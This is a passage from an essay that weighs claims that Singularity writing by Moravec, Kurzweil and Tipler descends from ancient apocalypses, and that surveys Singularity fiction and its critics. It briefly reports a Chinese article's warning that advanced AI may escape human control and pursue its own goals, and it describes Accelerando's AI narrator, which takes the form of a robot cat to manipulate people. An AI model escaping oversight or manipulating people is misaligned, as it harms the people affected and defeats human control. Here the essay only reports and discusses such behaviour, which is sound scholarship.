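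The ancient sources are 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, all Jewish works outside the Hebrew Bible, along with Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. They date from the centuries when Greek and then Roman rulers controlled Judea. Geraci leaves out the Book of Isaiah in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from his book on India and the United States. In Isaiah, God also promises new heavens and a new earth, but Geraci reads that promise as a metaphor. He also leaves out Hollywood disaster films, because no new world follows the disaster. These exclusions keep the term "apocalypse" from applying too widely.

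The modern sources are mainly Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) gives page numbers for the parallels he draws. The table sets some of the passages he cites beside lines from the ancient texts.

| Feature | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
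|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Heaven against earth, saints against sinners, souls against bodies | Mind against body, machine against biology, software against hardware |
| Alienation | 1 Enoch: "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail" | Moravec, *Mind Children*: death as a "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
| An imminent new world | 1 Enoch: "a new heaven shall appear" | Moravec, *Robot*: "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought" |
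| Purified bodies | Paul, 1 Corinthians: "the dead shall be raised incorruptible, and we shall be changed" | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: "a virtual body will do just fine" |

The word "alienation" covers a wide range of grievances here. The speakers in 1 Enoch complain that sinners have "laid their yoke heavily upon us". Geraci argues that even prosperous Jews could feel alienated under foreign rule because it put their covenant with God in doubt. Moravec complains that people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, taking what they know with them. But political oppression and poor memory are very different, and they look alike only when a critic describes both in general terms.

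The match with Paul is closer than the table can show. Paul says that the dead will rise into the new life and the living will be changed, and he writes "we" because he expects to be one of the living. Moravec and Kurzweil also describe a way in for each group. They predict that living people will upload their minds into machines, and that later minds with enormous computing power will "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil also hopes to be among the living.

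### Resurrection and providence

Uploading and simulation both depend on the idea that a person is a pattern in a brain. If so, a good enough copy of the pattern is the person, whether an engineer scans it from a living brain or reconstructs it after death. Reconstruction is much harder. Paul could leave it to an all-knowing God, but Moravec's simulators would have to recover the fine structure of brains that decayed centuries ago.

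Paul and Moravec also disagree about bodies. Geraci points out that most apocalyptic believers objected only to their present, sinful bodies and expected God to give them glorified ones. Moravec's uploaded minds start in robots and eventually do without bodies. This is closer to Plato's view that a philosopher should welcome the soul's release from the body.

In the ancient texts, God has settled the outcome in advance, so believers can remain optimistic even when they see evil winning everywhere. Moravec and Kurzweil give evolution this role. They describe technology as a continuation of biological evolution that leads inevitably to machines greater than ourselves, and they welcome the result. Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, suggests that such machines may follow from the laws of physics.

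Evolution differs from divine providence in that it protects nobody. In the preface to *Mind Children*, Moravec foresees a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". His account also lacks a last judgement. In Revelation, God judges the dead by what they did in life. Moravec's nearest equivalent is the market, where he thinks "antisocial software would sell poorly".

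The theologian Michael DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, noticed a similar gap when he read Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. All three hope that information technology will save individuals and the cosmos, but he observes that getting rid of death is not the same as redemption. Uploading a cruel man's mind would extend his life without making him less cruel.

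Geraci and Robinson also find a similarity in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and the New Jerusalem appears. Moravec's robots first give people a life of "comfortable tribalism", and people leave biology behind only later. Geraci and Robinson call the influence obvious, but a simpler explanation is that building machines that do our work is easier than copying a brain, so anyone who expected both would probably put them in that order.

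### Authors who fit badly

Geraci admits that some of the authors he studies don't follow the pattern. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, so his vision of the future doesn't require uploading. David Levy, who writes about robots, never makes clear whether he expects people to upload their minds or become cyborgs, although he has expressed sympathy for Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci still counts both men as supporting authors.

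Good and Vinge, the founders of the Singularity story, fit the apocalyptic pattern less well than Warwick does. Good's argument has no divided world and no complaint about the body. He mentions utopia, but the self-improvement loop he describes would run the same way if everyone died. Vinge held that we can't see what the new world will be like, whereas Revelation describes its new world in detail, including the measurements of the city wall.

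The rule that excludes Hollywood films also excludes forecasts that machines will kill everyone. Thomas Moynihan, who writes about the history of ideas at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes much the same distinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He argues that the idea of human extinction is modern. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction removes the only creatures known to care about morality and leaves the rest of the universe as it was.

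Geraci's comparison is therefore much better evidence about Moravec and Kurzweil than about Singularity writing in general. He never claimed the category was uniform, but later critics who apply the label to anyone worried about AI leave out the part of the definition that made it precise.

### Krüger, Tipler and the Omega Point

Oliver Krüger's *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021) separates two groups that Geraci treats as one movement. Transhumanists, whose movement began in California in the 1960s, want to improve people through smart drugs, special diets, better prosthetics or freezing the dead. "Technological posthumanists" (Hayles used "posthuman" in a different sense) expect machines to take over from people. They see human immortality as a welcome side effect of the machines' progress. Krüger, a scholar of religion,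 puts Moravec, Kurzweil, Tipler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in this second group. None of the four referred to the transhumanist movement before the early 2000s.

The distinction matters for identifying apocalyptic thinking, because someone who takes pills in the hope of reaching 120 wants more of the present world, while Moravec wants a different one.

Tipler is the clearest religious case. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he argues that life will spread through the universe and that human beings will survive as simulations in gigantic computers. As the universe collapses, the amount of information processed will approach infinity at what he calls the Omega Point, which he identifies with God. His theory requires the universe to stop expanding and ultimately collapse, which he regards as proven. Most cosmologists now think the expansion is speeding up, which is evidence against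 such a collapse.

The idea of the Omega Point comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Moynihan describes him as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, watching the moon rise over the trenches and concluding that even a dying planet could not stop the growth of intelligence. Teilhard believed that technology was joining humanity into a kind of planetary brain. He later wrote that its perfection would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

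Kurzweil's six epochs resemble Teilhard's sequence, in which the universe goes from matter to life to mind and then converges on Omega. The two sequences match closely at the beginning and end, but that alone doesn't show that Kurzweil took his from Teilhard.

Krüger also gives evidence about the origin of the metaphor, on which Eden and others disagree. In the magazine *Omni* in 1983, ten years before his NASA talk, Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". So Eden is right about Vinge, though this doesn't show what von Neumann had in mind.

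Krüger concludes that the Singularity is "a cultural rather than a technological idea". But he has just explained that he is not assessing its technical feasibility, so "rather" is too strong. His history shows that the idea has cultural parts, including the American frontier and a belief in accelerating progress.

### Joachim of Fiore's third age

Revelation also fits Kurzweil poorly because its history gets worse until God intervenes, while his gets better all the time. A 2024 conference paper on computing and design proposes a medieval precursor who avoids this problem, Joachim of Fiore, a Cistercian monk who died in 1202. Joachim divided history into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity. The priests of the Old Testament belonged to the age of the Father, and the Church to the age of the Son. In the age of the Spirit, which was always about to begin, people would receive spiritual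 knowledge directly.

The paper matches Kurzweil's six epochs to Joachim's three ages. Atoms and DNA correspond to the Father, brains and technology to the Son, and the merger with machines and the waking universe to the Spirit. The last match is suggestive, since Kurzweil and Joachim both expect a final age of pure knowledge. The other two are much looser. DNA, for example, has no obvious similarity to the priests of ancient Israel, who belong to the age of the Father. Six epochs can be divided into three consecutive groups in ten ways, so a critic has a fair amount of room to find a grouping that fits.

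Joachim and Kurzweil lived eight centuries apart, and the paper links them partly through the historian David Noble, who connects Joachim with later inventors. The paper also offers its own theology, which it presents as speculation, in which several gods make the world together, as a model for many local AIs in place of one universal AI. It bases this on Elohim, the Hebrew word for God in Genesis, which is plural in form. But the word usually takes a singular verb in the creation story, and most scholars read it as one God. Teilhard, who wrote about evolution and intelligence in the twentieth century, remains a likelier source than Joachim for a scheme like Kurzweil's.

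### Three explanations of the likeness

There are at least three ways to explain why Moravec and Kurzweil resemble the ancient writers. Their ideas may descend from Christianity. The two men may have developed these ideas independently, because people everywhere fear death and hope to escape it. Or critics may have picked out the features that match and ignored the others.

A shared hope of escaping death is weak evidence that one story descends from another, because any people who can foresee their own deaths might come up with it. The name "Omega Point" is better evidence, since nobody would arrive at it from physics alone. Biologists make the same distinction. Birds and bats both have wings, but their last common ancestor did not fly. Wings evolved more than once because they are useful, so shared details with no obvious use are better evidence of common descent. Scholars who compare old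 manuscripts likewise look for strange mistakes that appear in both, because two scribes will seldom make the same one by chance.

By this standard, the case for descent is strong for Tipler and weaker for the others. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and discusses the need for a new religion, but he says he grew up on Tom Swift stories, and his Unitarian church taught him about many faiths. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, though he thinks we can see in hindsight how the desire arose. An explanation that works only in hindsight is weak evidence, because it might have explained some other desire equally well.

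The media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist and her co-authors argue that the AI industry's new prophets draw on an implicit collective memory of Jewish apocalypses, which the scholars call prophetic memory. On this account, the prophets' ideas could descend from the ancient texts even if none of them had read those texts. This is plausible, since people use biblical phrases every day without knowing where they come from. But without quotations or a record of reading, such a memory is very hard to distinguish from a coincidence.

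Moynihan describes a more careful version of the comparison. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that progress was a new idea, which people came to because the world kept not ending. He argued that they then used it to answer questions they had inherited from Christianity, such as what history is for. Blumenberg called this reoccupation, and it allows that the answers may be new even though the questions are inherited.

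Some work by critics of AI supports independent invention. Geraci says people predictably tend to see evil in charge of the world because human minds give extra weight to bad news. If so, the first two features on his list need no Christian source. In the 2019 symposium, Beth Singler traced both hope and despair about AI to anxiety, which is not specifically Christian. Moynihan notes that words for spiritual perfection in Sanskrit, Pali and Greek also suggest extinction or an end, and he attributes this to a quirk of Indo-European languages. But he includes an example from Arabic, which isn't an Indo-European language, so the double meaning more likely comes from a common human thought than from an accident of grammar.

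Some apocalyptic groups form in response to a particular disaster. Mabel Barltrop started the Panacea Society in Bedford, England, in 1919, just after the First World War. Its members, mostly wealthy single women and widows, believed that she was the daughter of God and that the Society's garden was the original Eden. Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, wrote in a rich country during decades of fairly steady growth. If fear drove them, it was probably the ordinary fear of dying.

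The easiest explanation for the resemblance to underestimate is selection, in which a critic picks the features that match. Suppose a critic could choose from twelve features of ancient apocalypses, and an unrelated text had a one-in-three chance of sharing each of them independently. About 61 per cent of unrelated texts would share at least four, and a table showing only those matches would make the resemblance look impressive. If the critic had named four particular features beforehand, only one unrelated text in 81 would share all of them.

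Geraci took his features from scholarship on the ancient texts, which somewhat limited his freedom to pick ones that fit. But his list leaves out the judgement of the dead and the heavenly messenger who reveals God's plan, even though "apocalypse" comes from the Greek word for "revelation". Other comparisons give a critic even more freedom. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* matches superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack comes before the messianic age in Jewish tradition, because both involve an ultimate trial or crisis, a feature broad enough to fit most war films.

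### Japan and India

Comparing cultures is a better test of whether the hope of uploading comes from Christianity. If it does, the hope should be weaker where Christianity has had less influence, unless American books have spread it there.

For comparison, Geraci (2010) used examples from Japan in which robots join the present world and people do not have to leave it. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in trees, rivers and things that people make. When Japanese factories brought in their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. The roboticist Minoru Asada told an interviewer that Japanese people see a machine as "a friend or partner".

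Geraci's comparison of Japan and the United States supports the view that ideas about the Singularity descend from religious apocalypses, but it has problems. He compares bold American predictions about the far future with Japanese rituals and attitudes to actual machines. Americans who use robots to weld cars don't expect to be uploaded either. Japan also had an ageing population and a government and industry that promoted robots heavily, so religion wasn't the only difference. The best-known Buddhist evidence is weaker than it sounds. Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, but in his Buddhism everything does, and he has said we can't be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci called his findings tentative and asked for considerably more data.

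Geraci also wrote in 2010 that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect robots there, and he later wrote a book about India and the United States. India is a useful comparison because Hindu tradition also has a corrupt age, the present Kali Yuga, which is the worst of four and gives way to a golden one. But the cycle then repeats, and by the traditional count the Kali Yuga has more than 400,000 years left. A Hindu could therefore recognise the new world on Geraci's list, but not the expectation that it is near. If Indian engineers who had not read Kurzweil expected a single, final transformation within their lifetimes, that would count against the idea that the Singularity story descends from Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Such engineers would now be hard to find, because the American vision has spread abroad.

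### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The appearance of this idea in a Chinese Communist Party journal suggests that it does not depend on a Christian inheritance.

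Diffusion is one possible answer. On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By 10 September Guangming Online had published a *Global Times* report of their warning, which David Cowhig translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Five days later a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about such fears. Its spokesman said that Beijing had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The warnings were therefore available in Chinese when the *Qiushi* article appeared two months later, but this does not prove that its author relied on American sources.

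The term "intelligence explosion" matters less than it seems to in English. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, as a looser "intelligence burst", and that the heads of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea very plain. Engineers working on such systems could think of Good's loop without drawing on Axios or the Bible.

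The article also contains little of Geraci's pattern. The warning takes up one sentence, and 青原 gives much more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the concentration of AI in rich countries. 青原 does not complain about the human body or mention uploading or a perfected world after the explosion. The proposed remedy is to keep AI under human control. Although the ending calls on countries to stand on the right side of history and to master AI like a "thousand-li horse", the legendary steed of Chinese tradition, the rider in that image is still human. China has therefore taken up the idea of an intelligence explosion without the salvation story, which suggests that the idea can spread without it.

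Someone who thinks the Singularity story descends from Christianity could reply that the Party's Marxism came from Europe, and that Löwith counted Marx among the heirs of Christian eschatology. This reply has some force, because Marx's working class suffers under a corrupt order and then brings in a classless world. But if the theory covers Marxists in Beijing as well as inventors in Massachusetts, it is hard to think of a place where it could be proved wrong. China is also an imperfect test of the opposite view, because it had its own movements that awaited the Buddha Maitreya and a renewed world.

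### What a likeness can establish

A structural likeness is a good reason to look for a connection, and in Tipler's case there is one, because he borrows openly from Teilhard. Without such a record, a likeness can't show where an author got an idea, and it is even weaker evidence of motive. Geraci thinks the old religious themes give the new books cultural authority. This is plausible in the United States, but only evidence about readers could confirm it, since some may have bought Kurzweil's books for other reasons, such as the charts.

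Critics sometimes also treat the likeness as evidence about the future. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, argues that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, so people have reason to doubt the latest one. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike earlier prophets, can point to real technical achievements. This difference weakens his argument a good deal, since it is a reason not to class them with the earlier prophets.

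Moynihan uses the comparison more practically. He thinks the risk from AI is real, and that people from a Christian culture should watch for ways they stretch a sensible idea to fit an old expectation. Some people who want safe AI expect it to answer every question and end history's troubles, much as earlier Christians expected of the millennium, but the argument for safe AI doesn't depend on that expectation. Moynihan suspects he did some stretching himself at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of extinction, where he wrote about an ultimate triumph of intellect over nature.

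## Criticism of Singularity fiction

Novelists had to imagine life after the Singularity in more detail than anyone else, because a story needs characters, conflicts, money and places to live. Vernor Vinge was a novelist himself, and his theory made this harder. Science fiction writers often extrapolate from present trends and ask how people would live with the results. That method stops working at Vinge's "opaque wall", the point beyond which superhuman minds shape events. A writer for Reason reported that many of the genre's leading authors would no longer speculate more than twenty years ahead.

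Some novelists had already imagined what comes after the Singularity. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), intelligent cells dissolve a scientist called Vergil Ulam, whom Bear named after the mathematician, and then cover North America in brown and white sheets. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion, the British novelist Charles Stross traced this kind of fiction back to Olaf Stapledon, who wrote in the 1930s about the species that would replace ours. Vinge could reply that these authors were making it up, which is fine in a novel but matters if someone later treats the novel as a forecast.

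### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge's first solution was to skip the event. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a small group of people come out of suspended animation about fifty million years from now. The continents have shifted, plants and animals have evolved, and the rest of humanity has vanished without trace. One of the leaders of the attempt to restart civilisation is then murdered. Stephens calls the murder and the disappearance of humanity two linked locked-room mysteries.

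The survivors' theories about humanity's disappearance include ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens. One survivor instead argues that almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially, and that people who extrapolated the curves had correctly predicted things that seemed absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the moon. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself. The speaker guesses that within another fifty years they could have reached any goal they could state without contradiction, and that fifty years after that their goals would have made no sense to us. The speaker concludes that the disappearance was a Singularity and that it is absurd to call it "the Extinction".

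Stephens takes this as the answer to the mystery and writes that humanity evolved and moved on. But the physical evidence is an empty planet, which extinction would also leave, so a reader who distrusts exponential curves can finish the book believing that everyone died. The detective can solve the murder because the suspects are still there to question, but no one who saw the disappearance remains. One of Vinge's characters concedes that to know what the Singularity is, "you have to be there when it happens".

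Vinge later turned the barrier in time into a barrier in space. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics limit how well anything can think in each region of the galaxy. Nothing thinks at the core, Earth lies in a slow zone without true AI, and superintelligences live at the outer edge. This lets Vinge put humans in the same plot as minds far beyond theirs. Stephens considers the device an admission of defeat by a writer who valued scientific rigour, because Vinge never explains the physics. The SF Encyclopedia notes that a superhuman being operates one of the characters, who becomes believable as a person only after he loses that connection.

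### *Accelerando*

Stross tried to narrate the Singularity as it happened. He began the stories that became *Accelerando* in 1998, according to a Hacker News comment posted under the name cstross. The first, "Lobsters", came out in 2001, according to Locus magazine's *Charles Stross* (2011), and the novel followed in 2005. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) called it the "quintessential novel of the Singularity genre".

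Manfred Macx, the first hero of Stross's *Accelerando*, gives away his business ideas, and the people who get rich from them make sure he never has to pay for anything. He gets a call from what appears to be a Russian AI that wants to defect, but the callers turn out to be uploaded California spiny lobsters who want to escape from humans. He finds them a place on an automated factory bound for space and argues that uploaded minds need legal rights. When a man called Bob objects that the lobsters are only software, Manfred replies that people will say the same about Bob once he has uploaded.

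Manfred's daughter Amber goes to Jupiter and then, as an upload, to an alien communications router. Meanwhile, machines and enhanced minds take Mercury apart to build computers that orbit the sun, and then start on the other planets. Stross's characters call the most advanced of these minds the Vile Offspring. The Offspring trade under Economics 2.0, in which no human can compete, and for a time they value people as a kind of currency. The remaining humans retreat to Saturn and eventually to a brown dwarf, a dim failed star outside the solar system, where they have plenty but are still far poorer than the Offspring.

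At the router, Amber's crew find out how machine civilisations end. Fast minds want to stay near their star, where signals arrive quickly. A message takes more than four years to reach the star nearest to ours, which would feel like over four million years to a mind a million times faster than ours. No trader can leave the market for that long. The machines therefore compete in one place until they run short of matter and bandwidth, and each new form of economy destroys the minds that created it.

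A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* doubts this even for very impatient traders. A trader could buy a contract whose value depends on a slightly later contract, and so on down a chain to a claim on the distant star. Similarly, an investor who plans to sell next week may still buy shares in a mine that will take ten years to open.

Stephens credits Stross with writing straight through the Singularity, which Vinge avoided, but Stross needed an unusual narrator to do it. A bulletin in the novel explains that outsiders cannot really know what is happening inside the cloud of computers around the sun, yet a few lines later it reports that in there "Death is abolished, life is triumphant." In the comments on the LessWrong post, a user who identifies himself as Stross explains that the narrator is Aineko, a powerful AI that takes the form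 of a pet robot cat because this makes people easier to manipulate. The claim that death is abolished therefore comes from a machine with purposes of its own, and the people in the last chapter are simulations that it is running.

### A mirror for politics

*Singularities* (2013), which began as Joshua Raulerson's doctoral thesis, was the first book-length study of the Singularity by a cultural theorist. Raulerson argues that people kept their faith in technological progress through years of economic crisis, political failure and environmental damage, and he treats the Singularity as a metaphor for the hopes and fears of that period. He mainly studies "postcyberpunk" fiction, which followed the 1980s cyberpunk stories of hackers and giant corporations. He thinks that these novels and the supposedly factual forecasts influence each other.

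Raulerson, quoted by Stephens, explains that the metaphor suits so many people because nobody can see past the event. Anyone can therefore use it as an "ideological mirror" and present a partisan programme as where history was heading anyway. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books similarly remarked that each vision of what lies behind the opaque wall becomes as good as any other. Raulerson's general thesis is hard to refute, because almost any idea that catches on will express some of the hopes and fears of its time. His claim about the mirror is more useful, since it implies that writers with opposed politics can be expected to imagine opposed futures beyond the Singularity.

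Stephens looked for exactly that. His free-market example is Tom Purdom's story "Bank Run", which Raulerson had also discussed. Its hero is a banker on a planet with no central government, where businesspeople enforce the rules by shunning cheats. A man he refused a loan sends soldiers to kidnap him, and he escapes by outbidding his enemy in a series of deals during the chase. Machines there can build almost any object. When they first appeared on Earth, prices and wages fell by about seventy per cent, but after some twenty years of disruption the bankers were back in business. Stephens complains that the Singularity has changed nothing.

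He starts the Marxist version with Marx, who held that capitalism's own growth would destroy it. Friedrich Engels observed that Marx gave only "very dark hints" about life after the revolution, so Marx's predictions also stopped at an opaque wall. In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), posthuman visitors arrive at a backward colony and exchange advanced technology for stories. The revolutionary Burya Rubenstein asks them for a machine that can make anything, and it wipes out the old economy. But Rubenstein's methods become steadily more Stalinist, and Stross is plainly making fun of him.

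Purdom's economics deserve more credit than Stephens gives them. Purdom points out that his machines still need energy, raw materials and designs, and cannot manufacture social status. Cory Doctorow, whose politics are very different, makes the same assumption in *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003). In the novel, nobody lacks goods or has to stay dead, and people compete for "Whuffie", a currency that measures how much others respect them. The two writers agree about what would still be scarce even though they disagree about who should run society, which suggests that they were reasoning about scarcity and not simply reflecting their own views.

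The case for a free-market Singularity in fiction is also weak. Stephens rests it mainly on "Bank Run", which he calls an exception and admits is not openly about the Singularity. He also links the idea to the early 1990s, when Vinge spoke to NASA and others were declaring that the fall of the Soviet Union had ended history. But Vinge had already used the idea in *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986, before the Soviet Union fell.

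### Finance and the sublime

Steven Shaviro's "The Singularity Is Here", a 2009 essay in the Marxist collection *Red Planets*, analyses Stross's *Accelerando* in terms of capitalism. According to Michael Froggatt's summary in Strange Horizons, Shaviro calls the Singularity "a fantasy of finance capital", in which everyone gets abundance without any social or political change. Shaviro illustrates this with the novel's corporate AIs, which pursue "computational surplus value". Surplus value is Marx's term for the value workers produce beyond their wages, which the employer keeps.

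Stephens develops the comparison through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. An option to buy wheat at $200 a tonne is worth $30 a tonne on its last day if wheat then costs $230, and nothing if wheat costs less than $200. Stross describes Economics 2.0 as a replacement for both money and options trading, with prices that depend on the traders' desires and experiences. Stephens reads this as an exaggerated picture of the derivatives market.

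Shaviro's reading suits *Accelerando* well, partly because Stross wrote the same idea into the novel. Manfred spends the early chapters looking for laws that can cope with "sentient corporations". The reading is less convincing as an account of the Singularity in general. The self-improving machine that Good described needs a better design at each step, and a state laboratory with no shareholders could supply one. A critic who uses a satire to explain its target will also tend to repeat the satirist's criticisms.

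Stephens borrows from Fredric Jameson the idea that people can understand a derivative only after the event. That was true of some of the contracts behind the 2008 crisis, but banks have priced ordinary options by formula since the 1970s. In an essay on the novelist Don DeLillo, the literary scholar Alison Shonkwiler cautions against describing markets as too vast and abstract to comprehend. She calls such descriptions the "financial sublime" and argues that critics who write this way add to the power of finance and make it harder to hold anyone to account.

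In aesthetics, the sublime is something so large or powerful that it both frightens and thrills us, such as a storm at sea watched from the shore. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, gets a similar effect from the Singularity. The title of his essay *Terrible Angels* (Broderick, 2012; Author Wars lists an earlier version from 2000) recalls Rilke's line that every angel is terrifying. The essay opens with the electric railways and spotless kitchens of an old dream of "tomorrow's city". Broderick sets them beside Ground Zero, the broken power plants of Iraq and the last Space Shuttle on its way to a museum, and says that we accelerated by mistake into "Gothic mode". He then suggests that this might be a brief blip in a curve that is still remaking the future.

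Shonkwiler's warning also applies to the opaque wall. A reader who is thrilled that nobody can see the future has less reason to ask who is building it. Broderick tries to separate the evidence from the feeling. In a comment posted under his name on a 2007 column by Doctorow, he calls the Singularity a metaphor that comes from "the screaming upward curve of an exponential graph". Everything else, he says, is guesswork, mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads".

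### "The rapture of the nerds"

The joke Broderick was complaining about comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, in which a character dismisses the Singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Other people soon turned the phrase into "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Protestants believe that the Rapture is the moment when Christ will lift the faithful into heaven. The speaker, Ellen Ngwethu, is mocking the Outwarders, who wanted to leave humanity behind. She is not an impartial judge. Shalizi's *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* describes her society as a socialist utopia of thirty billion people that runs on "crass self-interest" and the belief that might makes right. In the novel, the Outwarders did turn themselves into superhuman minds, so even the original joke was about their faith and did not imply that they were wrong.

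MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues, Stross said that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where and planned to ask him again. No earlier source has been traced, so critics cite *The Cassini Division*.

Satirists treated the Singularity as a story of religious salvation several years before most academics did. Stross and Doctorow published the comic stories "Jury Service" in 2002 and "Appeals Court" in 2004, and later built them into the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). In an interview with Kurzweil from about 2005, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, Doctorow wrote that the idea had "all the trappings of spirituality", because it promises that those who live rightly will shed their flesh and ascend. He said his own Singularity stories had the same relation to futurism as romance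 novels have to love.

In Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular* (2007), a fundamentalist president starts a Singularity to hasten the real Rapture. Within two chapters, tiny machines digest the planet and hackers restore it by making the machines run backwards. In a 2008 story by Robert Chase, the AI at war with humanity turns out not to exist. A lonely programmer who wanted something to worship had grown tired of waiting for the Singularity and written viruses to imitate it. Both works predate Shaviro's essay (2009) and Raulerson's book (2013), and Geraci's main article on Apocalyptic AI also dates from 2008. Some scholars wrote earlier, including Hayles, who criticised Moravec in 1999.

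In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007), Doctorow contrasts two views of history. People who think the world has been getting worse since a lost paradise expect the decline to reach its lowest point eventually, which is the familiar apocalypse. People who believe in progress eventually run out of improvements to imagine, and at that point they place the Singularity, which he calls the "progressive apocalypse". This pattern fits Kurzweil better than the pattern of Revelation does.

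Broderick replied in the comments that he had addressed the joke in a book he wrote in 1996, before MacLeod made it. Some of the dead might return, he wrote, if they had had their heads frozen, but "nobody expects Jesus Christ to be there". He is right that reviving a frozen head would take engineering rather than a miracle, but he does not explain why engineers would make so many of the same promises as religion.

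### Whether satire spreads the idea

Geraci accepts that Stross and Doctorow look for ways uploading could go wrong, but he thinks they spread the idea anyway by making it familiar and comfortable. *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* shows how this might work. It is a murder mystery set at a Disney park, in a world where people keep backup copies of their minds. Readers have to accept the backups as ordinary to follow the mystery.

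Geraci gives no evidence about actual readers, but some exists. The LessWrong post recommends *Accelerando* as a picture of how a fairly gentle transition to superhuman AI might go, and says that its broad strokes still "feel kinda reasonable". Stross replied that most of humanity is dead by chapter eight, and the other user admitted missing or forgetting the point about the narrator. A review on Fourmilab treats the scenario as essentially Kurzweil's. Another commenter on the post suspects that some people read such warnings in the 2000s and decided to build what they had read about. Stross himself said in 2012 that he was "a skeptic, not a hater" and that uploading to "AI heaven" would be kind of cool.

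These readers are a few enthusiasts who chose to write in public, and they may have liked the Singularity before they opened the book. Familiarity with an idea also may not lead to approval. Someone who first learns about uploading from the enslaved lobsters in *Accelerando* may be warier of it than someone who first reads about it in Kurzweil. To test the effect of fiction, researchers could give *Accelerando* to one group of newcomers and an unrelated novel to another, and ask both groups before and after reading how likely uploading is and whether they would want it. Geraci's claim is more plausible as a claim about how likely readers think uploading is than about whether they want it.

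### From novels to forecasts

A novel can be a counterexample to a forecast. Kurzweil argues that cheap computing, brain scanning and nanotechnology will lead to long life and abundance for everyone. Stross assumes the same three technologies, but in his story most of the human race is killed. If that story is coherent, the technologies alone do not guarantee Kurzweil's outcome, and he needs a further argument for why machines that can outcompete people would look after them. Critics can help by checking the story's coherence. The LessWrong commenter's chain of contracts is a good example of such a check, because if distant stars were worth buying, the refugees at the brown dwarf would not be safe for long.

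Showing that a future is possible does not make it likely, and the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true. Ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, have only about an 11 per cent chance of all being right, which is also a problem for scenario writing such as *AI 2027*. Novelists are also biased by the needs of storytelling. As the LessWrong post acknowledges, Stross was trying to tell a story that human beings could follow, so he needed characters who were still recognisably human near the end. Their survival is not evidence about our own chances.

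A gift for satire does not make someone a good forecaster, and no interpretation of *Accelerando* could settle whether Stross's predictions about AI are right. In the same comments, he called present-day AI a bubble and said he was pretty certain it would burst within months. A reader asked him for something testable, such as the probability that Nvidia's share price would fall by a given amount in six months.

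Doctorow's article compares uploading to the Rapture, but he got a concession from Kurzweil by asking a technical question. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had proposed using evolutionary algorithms to turn a brain scan into a working mind. Such an algorithm generates many variations of a program, keeps the best, varies those and repeats. Doctorow pointed out that this requires a test for which variation is best, and asked how a machine could tell which of a trillion brain models was most like a conscious mind. Kurzweil admitted that the step was "a sleight of hand", and said that his next book would replace it with research on how each region of the brain works.

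## Histories of the idea and of whom it serves

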